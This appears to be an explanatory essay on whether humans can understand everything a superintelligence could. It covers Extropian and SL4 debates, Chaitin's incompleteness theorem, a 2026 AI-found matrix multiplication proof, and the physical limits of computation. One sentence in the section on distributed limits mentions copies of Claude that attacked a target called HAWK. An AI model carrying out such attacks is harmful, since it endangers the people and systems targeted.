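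Yudkowsky replied within four hours, using a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle had imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and he concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand Chinese either. Yudkowsky thought this was a mistake, because the man is only doing the job of a processor, and the mind running on a processor can understand Chinese even if the processor understands nothing. For the same reason, someone who simulates a superintelligence on paper may have no idea what it is thinking.

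He also tried to prove that human understanding has limits. If the shortest program that describes a pattern is larger than a person's brain, he argued, the person can still run it by copying small pieces from paper, working on them and writing down the results, but can never understand the whole system. In a later message, Yudkowsky added that the real understanding would then be in the paper, and the person would be "an unnecessarily complex CPU".

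Corbin accepted that simulating a mind is different from understanding it, but he had in mind someone more like a mathematician who has followed an enormous proof, knows what the result and many of the intermediate results mean, and can look up the rest. He gave the example of a child who works out that 56,144 × 983 = 55,189,552. The child doesn't grasp this at a glance, but has checked each step, and Corbin thought only the checking mattered.

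Sandberg found this too weak, because it is more like knowing where something is written down than knowing what it says. When he understands an idea, he can usually draw conclusions from it and use it. But he agreed with Corbin that nearly all people can in principle understand the same things, though some would find it so hard that they never would in practice.

### Understanding at a chosen level of detail

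By Sandberg's own definition, to understand something is to represent it well enough to predict what it will do and how it will interact with other things, at some suitable level of detail. A rabbit understands carrots well enough to dig them up and eat them. A farmer can also grow them, and a biologist may know about their chemistry and genes. By this definition, no finite being can understand everything at every level of detail, because some things are too large to represent and can't be compressed. Some kinds of understanding also have time limits, so someone who needs a week to work out where to kick the ball doesn't understand how to play football.

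Goertzel once remarked on the AGI list that people cannot understand systems with more algorithmic information than their own brains. Like Yudkowsky's proof, this measures a system by its shortest program. Sandberg's definition shows that the remark holds only for exact and complete understanding, which people hardly ever need. A liter of air contains more than 10²² molecules, so an exact description of where they all are takes at least that many bits, far more than Moravec allowed for the brain's memory. Yet a student can use one short equation to predict how the pressure changes when the air gets hotter. Goertzel's own definition of a pattern allows for this kind of approximation. *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* (Goertzel 2002) defines a pattern in something as a simpler process that produces it "approximately at least".

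Algorithmic information is also a poor measure of how much there is to understand. *Complexity and Intelligence*, a later essay by Yudkowsky, points out that the fastest way to increase it is to make random changes. If someone scrambled a computer's wiring, an exact description of the computer would get much longer, but a superintelligence would have nothing new to understand.

Sandberg also suggested that two minds might each understand everything that can be understood, but in terms that neither could translate into the other's. Corbin doubted this. Using Kepler's discovery that the planets move in ellipses as an example, he thought that any rival account of the same data would have the same structure, and that people would find the match much more easily than they had found either account. He gave no argument that the match would be easy to find. Turing's work gives a reason to doubt it,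 since no general method can tell whether two programs always produce the same results.

### The trillion-year mathematician

On October 5, Corbin described an imaginary conversation with a mathematician who has just spent a trillion years on one question and now knows that X implies Y. X holds under conditions A, B, C, D, E and quite a few more that he would have to look up in his notes. Each condition has its own explanation, which has further explanations of its own. A superintelligence had found the result in 2061. The mathematician denies that any project is beyond him in principle. He says the superintelligences don't understand the things he can't understand either, because those things "just work".

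Corbin's example of something that just works was a chess ending. Computers had shown that a king, rook and bishop can beat a king and two knights, but a win can take more than 200 moves. For most of those moves, the pieces move around the board in no apparent pattern, and even a grandmaster sees no progress. If the moves have no pattern, a superintelligence can only store them in a list, which a person can also do with a notebook.

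Yudkowsky answered that Corbin had chosen a convenient case, because the mathematician's subject happens to divide into human-sized ideas, which divide into smaller human-sized ideas, and so on. He asked what would happen if X and Y were each too large for a human brain to hold, even though they were very compact compared with the system they described. A superintelligence could easily combine them and take them apart, while people couldn't form the concepts. He concluded that the systems people can divide into human-sized pieces are "a tiny subset" of all the systems some mind could divide.

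He put this in a sentence so dense that Robert Bradbury, another subscriber, asked whether more than a dozen people on the planet could understand it. Yudkowsky replied that there were "a few more than there were before". Charles Hixson didn't know the word "holonic" and called the sentence unchunkable. Yudkowsky explained that the word describes something that is both a whole made of parts and a part of a larger whole. His explanation removed one obstacle for Hixson, much as Corbin would have predicted, but the ideas in the sentence were still ones a human mind could hold.

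In his next reply, Corbin asked what the superintelligence has that the person lacks. Suppose it uses a million patterns that nobody can simplify. Then both of them have a list of a million items. The superintelligence keeps its list in very fast memory and the person keeps theirs in a filing cabinet, so the superintelligence may *feel* more in control. Corbin had a friend who got an A in calculus but didn't believe he understood it, and they decided he lacked only a "conviction demon", the feeling of understanding. Corbin thought this feeling would be easy to add.

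Faster access gives a thinker more than a feeling, because a person must bring two facts to mind together to notice that they fit. A million items make about 500 billion pairs, and considering one pair every second would take 16,000 years. Groups of three would take about 5 billion years, and groups of four more than a thousand trillion. Corbin could answer that his person has unlimited time, but then the difference he sets aside with "except for time and speed" is enormous.

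Corbin also said that he had always meant understanding a theorem, not discovering it, and that he was much less sure about creativity. This removes part of the disagreement. Yudkowsky had predicted that a person simulating a superintelligence would never find its patterns independently or by examining its internal state. Neither prediction covers a person whom the superintelligence is trying to teach. Yudkowsky did consider teaching in the chess example, where he bet that an AI would find patterns in the ending after all, and that people could understand some but not all of them if the AI explained them.

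### Whether the paper counts

Yudkowsky's proof compares a program with a brain, so it matters whether a person's notes count as part of their mind. If they do, the proof fails, because the notes have no size limit. But then Searle's man understands Chinese, because his rulebook is also part of his mind. Anyone who can follow rules would be universally intelligent, including many children well below Corbin's threshold, and the claim would be trivial. If the notes don't count, the proof works for exact understanding of very large patterns.

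The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed a standard in 1998 that falls between these. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. They argued that the notebook is part of his memory because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts its contents. Corbin's mathematician doesn't meet this standard, because answering a question about one of his intermediate results might require another two-million-year search.

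Notes do help, however. In the 1998 debate between Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan called paper an important aid to thought, though he suspected that even with plenty of it, an engineer might be unable to keep track of a whole modern processor design. He had heard people say that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. Each part of a 747 has engineers who understand it, and Corbin could say that an immortal person could learn every part in turn. This person might forget much about the engines while mastering the landing gear, but could relearn it from their notes.

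Size is one problem, and another is that people can hold only a few ideas in mind at once. Psychologists often put the number at about four. That is enough to understand a subject that divides neatly. If every idea consists of four simpler ones, ten levels can organize a million facts, and someone can get from the top idea to any fact in ten steps. It is less helpful for understanding an idea with a thousand parts that each make sense only in light of all the others.

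Yudkowsky's proof doesn't cover such ideas if their descriptions fit in a brain. DeepSeek-V3's parameters, for example, would easily fit by Moravec's estimate, but nobody can fully explain how they produce the model's answers. The explanation may not divide into pieces small enough for a person to understand, or researchers may not have found it yet because they have had only a few years to look. In his second-round argument, Yudkowsky described patterns like this as possible but did not prove that any exist.

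### How small the subset is

Depending on how we count, people may be able to understand only a tiny fraction of the patterns a superior mind can. Suppose people could grasp every pattern with a description of up to a billion bits, and a superior mind could manage 100 bits more. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible descriptions, so people could grasp only about one in 10³⁰ of the patterns the superior mind could, even though 100 bits hold only about 13 characters of text. By the same count, the superior mind could grasp only a tiny fraction of the patterns a slightly larger mind could.

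If we weight patterns as AIXI weights programs, simple ones count far more than complicated ones, and the ones people can understand could make up most of the total. A third option is to count only patterns that occur in the world and make a difference to someone. Sandberg noted that mathematics suits human brains and also describes much of physics remarkably well, which favors Corbin. He added that mathematics has trouble with complex systems, which he equated with "everything interesting". Nobody has a fair sample for this third measure, because people mostly notice the patterns they can understand. Yudkowsky didn't say which measure he meant, so we can infer little from his word "tiny" about what people would miss.

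### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, later reached nearly the same conclusion as Corbin. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls people universal explainers, meaning they can create any explanation that any being could. He points out that a small improvement sometimes makes a system universal. For example, a writing system with a separate sign for each word needs a new sign for every new word, but an alphabet can spell words that nobody has thought of yet. Deutsch thinks something similar happened when people became able to explain things.

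He relies on the universality of computers to rule out minds of a higher kind. If thinking is a physical process, a universal computer can carry out any thinking that a superior mind does. A person with enough external memory can do whatever a universal computer does. The superior mind's only advantages can therefore be speed and memory, and people can add to their own with technology.

The astronomer Martin Rees objected in a 2017 essay that computing something is different from comprehending it. A few lines of code can draw the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape, but nobody who has only read the code can picture the shape the way they picture a circle. Yudkowsky drew the same distinction, and it shows a gap in Deutsch's argument. The universality of computers implies that a person could simulate the superior mind, but Deutsch's argument also requires that the person could come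 to understand its explanations, which depends on what human brains can learn.

Deutsch also argues that if some part of reality were beyond all human explanation, it could affect the part we think we understand, and our explanations of that part would then be no better than appeals to the supernatural. This conclusion is too strong, because a limited explanation can work well without a deeper one. Babylonian astronomers, for example, predicted eclipses of the Moon without any idea of gravity.

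Other critics think it would be surprising if evolution had given people unlimited understanding. The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that the human mind has a fixed scope, like any other product of biology. Rats can learn many mazes, but not one in which they must turn at every junction with a prime number, and he expects that some questions are as far beyond people as that maze is beyond rats. Deutsch can reply that rats don't explain anything, much as Corbin could reply to Leitl. But neither Deutsch nor Corbin has shown that there is only one kind of ability to explain.

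Added memory could close the gap in Deutsch's argument if it were inside the brain, where the person could think with it. Rafal Smigrodzki had proposed something like this in the 2002 thread. He agreed with Yudkowsky that present-day people have limits, but thought they could eventually rebuild their brains to understand anything that can be understood. He answered the objection that this would no longer be human understanding by saying that the rebuilt minds would be continuing a human project, whereas no ape had ever set out to become human. His version is easier to defend than Corbin's because he does not claim that an ordinary adult is already intelligent enough.

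### An AI method that people learned

In October 2026, mathematicians had a chance to learn an important result that an AI had found first. It concerned matrix multiplication, which combines two square grids of numbers into a third. The method taught in schools takes about n³ multiplications for grids with n rows and n columns. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* calculates that, for grids with 1,024 rows, applying his method repeatedly reduces the number of multiplications from about 1.07 billion to 282 million. Later methods lowered the exponent, which is 3 in the school method, to 2.371177. On October 2, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that an exponent of 2.25 is possible.

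*What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes the argument as 13 pages long and non-constructive, meaning it proves fast methods exist without providing one. Outside researchers soon re-proved the result, as Andreas Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). By October 22, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) had explained the proof, extended it to other number systems, and shown that no combination of its ingredients can give an exponent below 2.25. Eight days later, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave an explicit method.

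Pass's method uses the fact that one multiplication can do the work of two. Multiplying 7 by 12,011 gives 84,077, which contains both 7 × 12 = 84 and 7 × 11 = 77. This saves nothing by itself, because a longer number takes more work to multiply. Pass does better with polynomials, expressions such as 3 + 2z + 5z², whose coefficients play the part of digits:

1. He wants to multiply many polynomials by the same polynomial, A. In place of the originals, he multiplies A by the difference between each one and a shifted copy of the next.
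2. When he adds up the results, also shifted, everything in the middle cancels. Only the first and last products remain, with a gap of zeros between them.
3. He can read off the first product and use the differences to recover the others one by one.
4. He fits part of another product into the gap. This adapts a construction in OpenAI's proof, which got three small products out of one larger multiplication.

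This way, c multiplications give c + 2 results, and each polynomial he multiplies by A is only one coefficient longer than the originals. Repeating the trick in more variables increases the saving. According to Pass's formula, c = 10 brings the exponent as close as we like to 2.367, which beats the old record. With c = 100 the limit is 2.261, and it approaches 2.25 as c grows. The method is useless in practice because its fixed overhead is enormous.

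Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, traced the advance to a single new technique, called the untwisting lemma. In 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had described an obstacle in a construction of Strassen's, where the same label marks a row in one block of the calculation and a column in another, so the blocks don't combine into a larger one. The lemma gets around this obstacle and, applied once to Strassen's construction, lowers the exponent from 2.479 to 2.322. Li proved the lemma with an uneven version of a method Strassen introduced in 1987. In November, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, published a simpler variant of OpenAI's proof that avoids some of its abstract machinery.

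Mathematicians chunked the proof, in Corbin's sense, by condensing it into a named lemma that they can now use without going back over OpenAI's argument. They have also drawn new conclusions from it, which meets Sandberg's stricter standard.

But one such case does little to settle the question. Corbin's claim covered everything that any mind could understand, and the AI had learned its mathematics from people, built on Strassen's ideas and written its proof in terms that experts already knew. Yudkowsky never denied that people could understand some of a superior mind's ideas. If the experts had failed to understand the proof, that would not have settled the question either, because they had spent weeks on it and Corbin allowed a trillion years.

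OpenAI's next paper on the subject, published on November 24, was harder to understand. It proves in 111 pages that no method can have an exponent below 2.25. Lean has checked the exponent, so mathematicians can know that it is right without knowing why, like Corbin's child with the multiplication. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, the computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found another major result in the proof, one that OpenAI had not announced. This result is a lower bound on the size of circuits that check a list for duplicates, and researchers had been stuck on this kind of problem since the early 1970s. Zamir called the text long and difficult to follow, and said it was unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed the result's importance before publishing it.

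## Whether the computation available in the universe limits every mind

Corbin gave his imaginary mathematician a trillion years and as much paper as he wanted, which no real mind has. In November 2002 Goertzel argued on the AGI list that every real mind, human or artificial, can solve almost none of the problems that exist, because it holds a finite amount of information. By then, physicists had worked out how fast a given amount of matter can compute and how much computing the universe can have done so far.

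### Goertzel's argument about finite systems

Rogers had told the list that a well-designed general intelligence would adapt to whatever kinds of problems it regularly met, as people do. Goertzel agreed, but thought that no amount of adapting could remove a more basic limit. He left some steps of his argument unstated. In full, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A finite system holds a limited amount of information.
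2. A system can't solve a problem that contains much more information than the system does.
3. Mathematical problems can contain any amount of information, so infinitely many of them are too large for any given system.
4. So the problems that a finite system can solve are "a zero percentage" of all the problems that mathematics can formulate.

He similarly claimed that a system holding far less information than the physical universe can solve only a very small percentage of the problems in it.

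Goertzel based the second step on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's view of Gödel's theorem, which he paraphrased as "You can't prove a twenty-pound theorem with a ten-pound formal system". He thought the same reasoning showed that a ten-pound AGI program can't solve a twenty-pound problem.

### What Chaitin proved

The image of pounds comes from Chaitin's *Gödel's Theorem and Information* (1982), where he uses it to describe something he would like to be able to say. His theorem is narrower and concerns statements that a particular string of digits contains more than *c* bits of algorithmic information, meaning that no program of *c* bits or fewer can print it. For any formal system that covers basic arithmetic and proves only truths, there is a value of *c* for which the system can't prove this statement about any string, even though it is true of all but finitely many strings.

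The proof uses a program that goes through every possible proof in the system, shortest first. When it finds a proof that some string contains more than 20,000 bits of information, it prints that string and stops. Suppose the program takes up 10,000 bits, including the system's axioms and rules. If it ever stopped, a 10,000-bit program would have printed a string that no program of that size can print. So it never stops, and the system has no such proof. Yet a million coin tosses would almost certainly produce a string with far more than 20,000 bits of information.

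The broader claim that theorems can't contain much more information than the axioms is false as stated. Calude and Jürgensen's *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* gives the counterexample n + 1 = 1 + n. If n is a random number with a million digits, this sentence contains more than three million bits of information, but axioms that fit on a page easily prove it. Calude and Jürgensen corrected the claim by subtracting a sentence's length from its information content. They proved that, by this measure, the theorems of a given system never exceed a fixed value.

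The limit *c* also doesn't show how powerful a system is. In *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, Raatikainen (1998) showed that *c* depends on the programming language used to measure information, and that for any system, some language makes *c* zero. A language that does this for set theory also makes *c* zero for the much weaker systems that set theory includes. In March 2001, on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, a defender of Chaitin replied that the information in the axioms at least gives an upper bound on a system's strength. Raatikainen allowed that something like this might hold, but insisted that information and strength don't correlate. In *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, Porter (2021) argues that a newer defense of Chaitin's reading also fails. Porter thinks the theorem shows that if we define randomness strictly, we can no longer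 certify that a string is random.

Chaitin's own paper shows that a little information can answer a huge number of questions. Suppose someone knows how many of the programs shorter than 1,000 bits eventually stop, a number that itself fits in 1,000 bits. They could run all the programs side by side until that many had stopped, and would then know that the rest never will. This would solve about 10³⁰¹ cases of the halting problem, but it would take so long that Chaitin called such an ideal axiom useless.

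So Goertzel's second step holds for proofs about algorithmic information, but not for problems in general. Chaitin did not think his results ruled out thinking machines. He thanked two colleagues for making him realize that Gödel's theorem is no obstacle to a practical AI based on formal logic.

### What share of all problems a mind can solve

A simpler version of Goertzel's conclusion still holds. A mind that runs for a finite time gives a finite number of answers, which is a zero share of infinitely many problems. But this is true of both a beetle and a computer the size of a galaxy, so we can't use it to judge which is more intelligent.

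For a machine that could run forever, the share of problems it can solve depends on the order in which we list them. A very simple machine can tell whether a number of any length is even by reading its digits and remembering only the last one, so it solves infinitely many problems. If we alternate these problems with questions about whether a number is prime, the machine solves half of the list. If we instead put nine questions about primes after each question about even numbers, it solves a tenth, although the list contains the same problems.

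Calude and Jürgensen avoid this difficulty by considering sentences of one length at a time. As the length increases, the chance that a true sentence is provable in a given system falls toward zero, while the chance that a sentence is true does not. This is an exact version of Goertzel's claim, at least for mathematical proof. However, nobody would have reason to ask about the vast majority of very long sentences.

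The same is true of practical problems. Suppose a doctor decides whether to operate on the basis of 20 yes-or-no facts about a patient. The facts can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million, and a rule for operating must give an answer for each combination. There are therefore 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible rules, and programs of 1,000 bits can express almost none of them. But nearly all of these rules are useless, because they treat patients who differ in one small detail as if they had nothing in common.

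AI researchers took up this argument again in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the idea of general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but argued that brains and AI models can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

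LeCun and several colleagues then argued in a paper that the brain covers only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems even in ideal conditions, and that people feel general because they can't see their own blind spots. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, they also relied on the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no single method can be the best at every problem. That theorem weights every possible problem equally, including all the useless rules for operating.

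The problems people care about usually have more structure. The Poggio Lab at MIT argues that any function a computer can evaluate efficiently must be built from simple parts, which makes it learnable in principle. If so, a mind could solve a negligible share of all possible problems and still solve most of those that matter. The point about blind spots is harder to answer, because people may never think of some important problems that a different mind would notice.

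### Whether generality needs infinite processing power

In April 2008, Goertzel told the AGI list that truly general AI requires infinite processing power, which physics probably doesn't allow. He added that mathematicians could not yet say how general an AI can be with a given amount of processing power.

Another subscriber replied that this was trivially true and that a different limit was more important. An agent that learns from rewards has to work out which of its past actions, in which situation, led to the current result. If any detail might matter, the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of sensors and with how far back the agent looks. A camera with 100 black-and-white pixels can produce about 10³⁰ pictures, and about 10⁶⁰ sequences of two pictures. Even in ordinary words, a description of a kitchen could fill pages if it included details as small as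 the fly on the right window.

The subscriber concluded that every useful intelligence needs built-in assumptions about the world. More time and memory can't remove these limits, and neither can learning, because a system that revises its own rules still needs some fixed procedure for revising them.

This is right about the need for assumptions, but they can be very weak. AIXI assumes only that simpler explanations are more likely, though it needs unlimited computing power to use that assumption. An image recognition program can assume that nearby parts of a picture belong together without assuming anything about kitchens in particular. Language models use the same learning method for medieval law and organic chemistry. A system's built-in assumptions may permanently limit what it can learn without ruling out much that anyone wants it to learn.

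Exponential growth can also be slow at first. *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a selection from the 2002 discussion, includes a reply that the problem "isn't as bad as it seems" because the exponent can be small. For example, if a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, a problem of size 1,000 takes about 10³⁰¹ steps. If it takes 2 to the power n/100 steps, the same problem takes only 1,024 steps, although one of size 10,000 still takes about 10³⁰. The respondent estimated that ordinary chips could reach human-level AGI before the computation required became too great.

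In *Patterns and intelligence*, an SL4 discussion from April 2002, one participant thought that evolution has a kind of general intelligence but uses too many resources, and that brains get far more out of the same space and time. How much any design can get out of a given amount of space and time depends partly on physics.

### The energy a computation needs

Carlsmith's upper limit for a 20-watt brain, about 7 × 10²¹ erased bits per second, came from Landauer's principle. The minimum energy for erasing a bit is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, times the temperature, times the natural logarithm of 2. Body temperature is 310 degrees above absolute zero, so:

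1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree × 310 degrees × 0.693 = 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The physicist Seth Lloyd explains this minimum in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). The basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state, so erased information must move into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Some operations, such as NOT, lose no information. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the input can be worked out from the output. AND gives 0 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so an output of 0 doesn't show which pair produced it. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any computation using only operations that lose no information. In principle, then, only discarding information and correcting errors require a minimum amount of energy.

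If a brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second and each one erases a bit, Landauer's principle would allow a machine to run about 670,000 times faster on the same power at the same temperature. Erasing a bit takes about a hundredth as much energy at 3 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of deep space.

Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* argues that the practical limit is much closer. At Landauer's minimum energy, a bit is as likely to be wrong as right, and a highly reliable bit takes about 50 times as much. Sending it along a wire takes roughly that much again for every nanometer. Cannell also thinks the larger synapses multiply signals with about 8-bit precision, which takes around 100,000 charged particles per multiplication. On these assumptions, the brain is within a factor of about ten of the energy limit for a computer of its size. Ordinary chips would then match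 its efficiency only near the end of Moore's law, with little room for improvement afterward.

This seems to contradict Carlsmith, who noted that a single pulse in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the energy needed to erase a bit. But suppose the pulse reaches 10,000 synapses, each using 100,000 particles with 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per particle:

10,000 × 100,000 × 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules = 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ joules

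That is about half the energy of ten billion erasures. The main disagreement is over how much of this work a mind needs. If a better design could avoid most of the precise multiplications, it could use far less energy than a brain, however efficiently the brain performs them.

Cannell's argument also concerns computing per watt, which doesn't limit total computing. A data center that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains.

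### The fastest possible kilogram

A computer's energy limits its speed even if it wastes none, because in quantum mechanics a system with less energy takes longer to change. In the 1960s the biophysicist Hans Bremermann used E = mc² to calculate the total energy in a kilogram of matter, divided it by Planck's constant, and concluded that a kilogram can process at most 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. Other physicists objected that he had misinterpreted the uncertainty principle.

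Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin later proved a firmer result. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a state that is clearly distinguishable from the old one, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a kilogram, Lloyd calculated:

2 × 9 × 10¹⁶ joules ÷ (π × 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) = 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second

This is four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each one then runs more slowly.

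| System | Operations per second | Compared with a brain at 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| One of the largest AI data centers of late 2026 | 10²¹ | 10⁵ times faster |
| 20 watts at body temperature, erasing one bit per operation | 7 × 10²¹ | 7 × 10⁵ times faster |
| Lloyd, a kilogram of ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁴ times faster |
| Bremermann, a kilogram | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 10³⁴ times faster |
| Lloyd, a kilogram converted entirely to energy | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 5 × 10³⁴ times faster |

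Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would be more than 34 powers of ten faster than the brain. With Leitl's estimate of 10²⁰ for the brain, the gap would still be more than 30 powers of ten, so disagreements about the brain's speed hardly affect the comparison.

To reach the limit, the one-kilogram computer would have to turn all of its mass into energy. In a volume of one liter, its memory would hold about 10³¹ bits at a temperature of several hundred million degrees, and Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. Correcting errors produces heat, so the computer would overheat if it made more than about one error in ten billion operations. Even at that rate, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about as much power as the Sun produces. Lloyd notes that nobody can control matter in this state and that there is no guarantee anyone will ever reach such limits.

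His figure for ordinary matter is lower. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each one stored a bit, and the forces between nuclei and electrons could flip it 10¹⁵ times a second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Getting data in and out would still be a problem, since reading even a hundredth of this memory at a trillion bits per second would take thousands of years.

The Extropians discussed designs closer to engineering. In December 2002 Robert Bradbury estimated that a computer proposed by the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler would have the capacity of 100,000 to a million human brains, and that power and cooling would prevent it from having much more. Leitl agreed that such limits were firm, calling the physics of computation "as real as science gets". But he pointed out that Bradbury was counting operations rather than stored bits. He thought a computer the size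 of a glass of water would have enough storage to hold at least one person, and perhaps one the size of a sugar cube would too.

These limits are the same whether a computer is made of cells or silicon. But a brain also has to keep its cells alive, stay near 37 °C, run on about 20 watts and be small enough at birth to fit through the birth canal. Machines can be larger and colder and can use more power, so the same physical laws allow them much more computation.

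### Limits that no intelligence can escape

Rogers argued on the Extropians list in May 2001 that people were forgetting such limits when they discussed superintelligence. Yudkowsky had said that an AI able to run on a tightly connected cluster could adapt itself to the Internet, or even to "a galactic abacus". Rogers replied that adapting was not the issue. As a distributed system gains computers, its performance peaks and then declines, and the peak comes earlier on a slow network. An AI spread across the Internet might therefore be less capable than the same AI on one cluster. He said that anyone could prove this with pencil and paper, and asked how an AI would get around the limit without magic.

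The speed of light alone causes serious delays. A signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to travel the 20,000 kilometers to the other side of the Earth, and a processor can perform about 67 million steps in that time. Smaller computers have the same problem if they are also faster. In Lloyd's one-liter computer, a bit could flip ten billion times while a signal crossed from one side to the other.

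Rogers was right that no amount of intelligence can overturn a proof, but a proof applies only to the kind of work it describes. Communication delays matter a great deal when every step needs results from distant machines, but very little when the parts of a job are nearly independent. For example, the copies of Claude that attacked HAWK worked mostly on their own and exchanged messages occasionally. People can also mistake a conjecture for a proven limit, as many did with the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

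### The computing capacity of the universe

Lloyd extended his calculation from a kilogram to everything within the distance light can have traveled since the Big Bang. In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), he used a density of 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic meter and an age of about ten billion years. This gives a mass of roughly 10⁵¹ kilograms and an age of 3 × 10¹⁷ seconds:

10⁵¹ kilograms × 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second per kilogram × 3 × 10¹⁷ seconds = 1.5 × 10¹¹⁹ operations

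Lloyd put the total at 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits, ignoring factors of about ten. The number of bits could also be 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information, but physicists can't determine whether it can without a quantum theory of gravity. By his deliberately high estimate, all the computers people had built by then had performed about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

The figure for the universe is slightly less than 2⁴⁰⁰, the number of possible programs that are 400 bits (50 bytes) long. If the whole universe had been testing these programs since the Big Bang, at one operation each, it would not yet have finished. This is a practical limit on every mind, because none can find even a 50-byte program by trying all the possibilities.

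In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman derived a limit on future computation from the accelerating expansion of the universe, which is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. They imagined a civilization that sends out machines at nearly the speed of light to turn matter into radiation and beam it home. Because space expands while the machines and the radiation travel, the civilization can collect only about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules, a small part of the energy now within reach.

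An accelerating universe also has a minimum temperature, about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, and a computer must use energy to stay colder than that. At that temperature, Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy per bit at 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules. Dividing the available energy by this amount gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits, close to Lloyd's figure for the past. Krauss and Starkman concluded that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years. In that time, computing power that doubled every 18 months would double 400 times, and so grow about 10¹²⁰-fold.

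A computer that lost almost no information could keep running on very little energy. Krauss and Starkman's *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (1999) considers this possibility, but argues that a civilization can only ever collect a finite amount of information and so could perform only a finite number of different computations. A mind that ran forever on such a computer would eventually have to repeat its thoughts.

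### Kurzweil's intelligent universe

In *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil (2002) predicted that intelligence would eventually use all of this capacity. He expected it to saturate the solar system in the 22nd century and, if it could also find shortcuts around the speed of light, such as wormholes, the whole universe within 300 years. He emphasized that the shortcuts were a conjecture. He reasoned that computing capacity was growing at least a thousandfold every decade, so in 30 decades it would grow by a factor of 10⁹⁰, enough to exceed Lloyd's 10⁹⁰ bits.

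This compares a growth factor with an amount of memory, but comparing speeds makes more sense. Kurzweil estimated that all human brains together perform 10²⁶ calculations per second and that all computers performed millions of times fewer, so at most about 10²⁰. Multiplying this by 10⁹⁰ gives 10¹¹⁰ per second, but Lloyd's limit for 10⁵¹ kilograms of matter is about 5 × 10¹⁰¹ per second. Kurzweil's growth would have to stop after about 270 years, even with wormholes and perfect engineering.

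If nothing can travel faster than light, growth will slow much sooner. The amount of matter a civilization can reach by expanding in all directions grows only with the cube of the time it has been expanding. After a thousand years at nearly the speed of light, it would need another 260 years to double the volume it had reached.

### Simulating the universe from inside

Kurzweil also said that nobody could simulate the whole universe without stepping outside it. Suppose the universe can hold N bits and a computer inside it can hold fewer, n. The universe has 2ᴺ possible states and the computer has 2ⁿ, so the computer has to represent many different states of the universe in the same way. Adding memory doesn't solve this, because the new memory is also part of the universe. The computer would also have to simulate itself, including its simulation of itself, and so on.

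Physicists might one day describe the universe with laws and a starting state simple enough to print on a page, just as one line of code can describe two million digits. But by Lloyd's estimate, calculating the present in full detail from that page would take at least 10¹²⁰ operations, as many as the universe has had available in its history. People can predict eclipses only because they can ignore almost everything except a few masses, positions and speeds. A superintelligence would also have to ignore some details, though it might choose them better than people do.

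### Whether intelligence levels off

If these limits are right, growth in computing power must eventually level off. But the highest limits are dozens of powers of ten above the brain's computing power, so they don't imply that intelligence will level off near the human level.

However, more computing may bring little benefit, depending on the method. Lloyd's fastest possible one-kilogram computer could perform 5 × 10³⁴ times as many operations as a brain in the same time. It could therefore check 5 × 10³⁴ times as many independent proofs, but if it tested every possible program, it could search only programs about 115 bits longer than a brain could.

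Some tasks have a maximum performance that no method can exceed. A child can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and no superintelligence can do better. Forecasts of chaotic systems such as the weather improve slowly, because small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend a forecast by only about 20 days.

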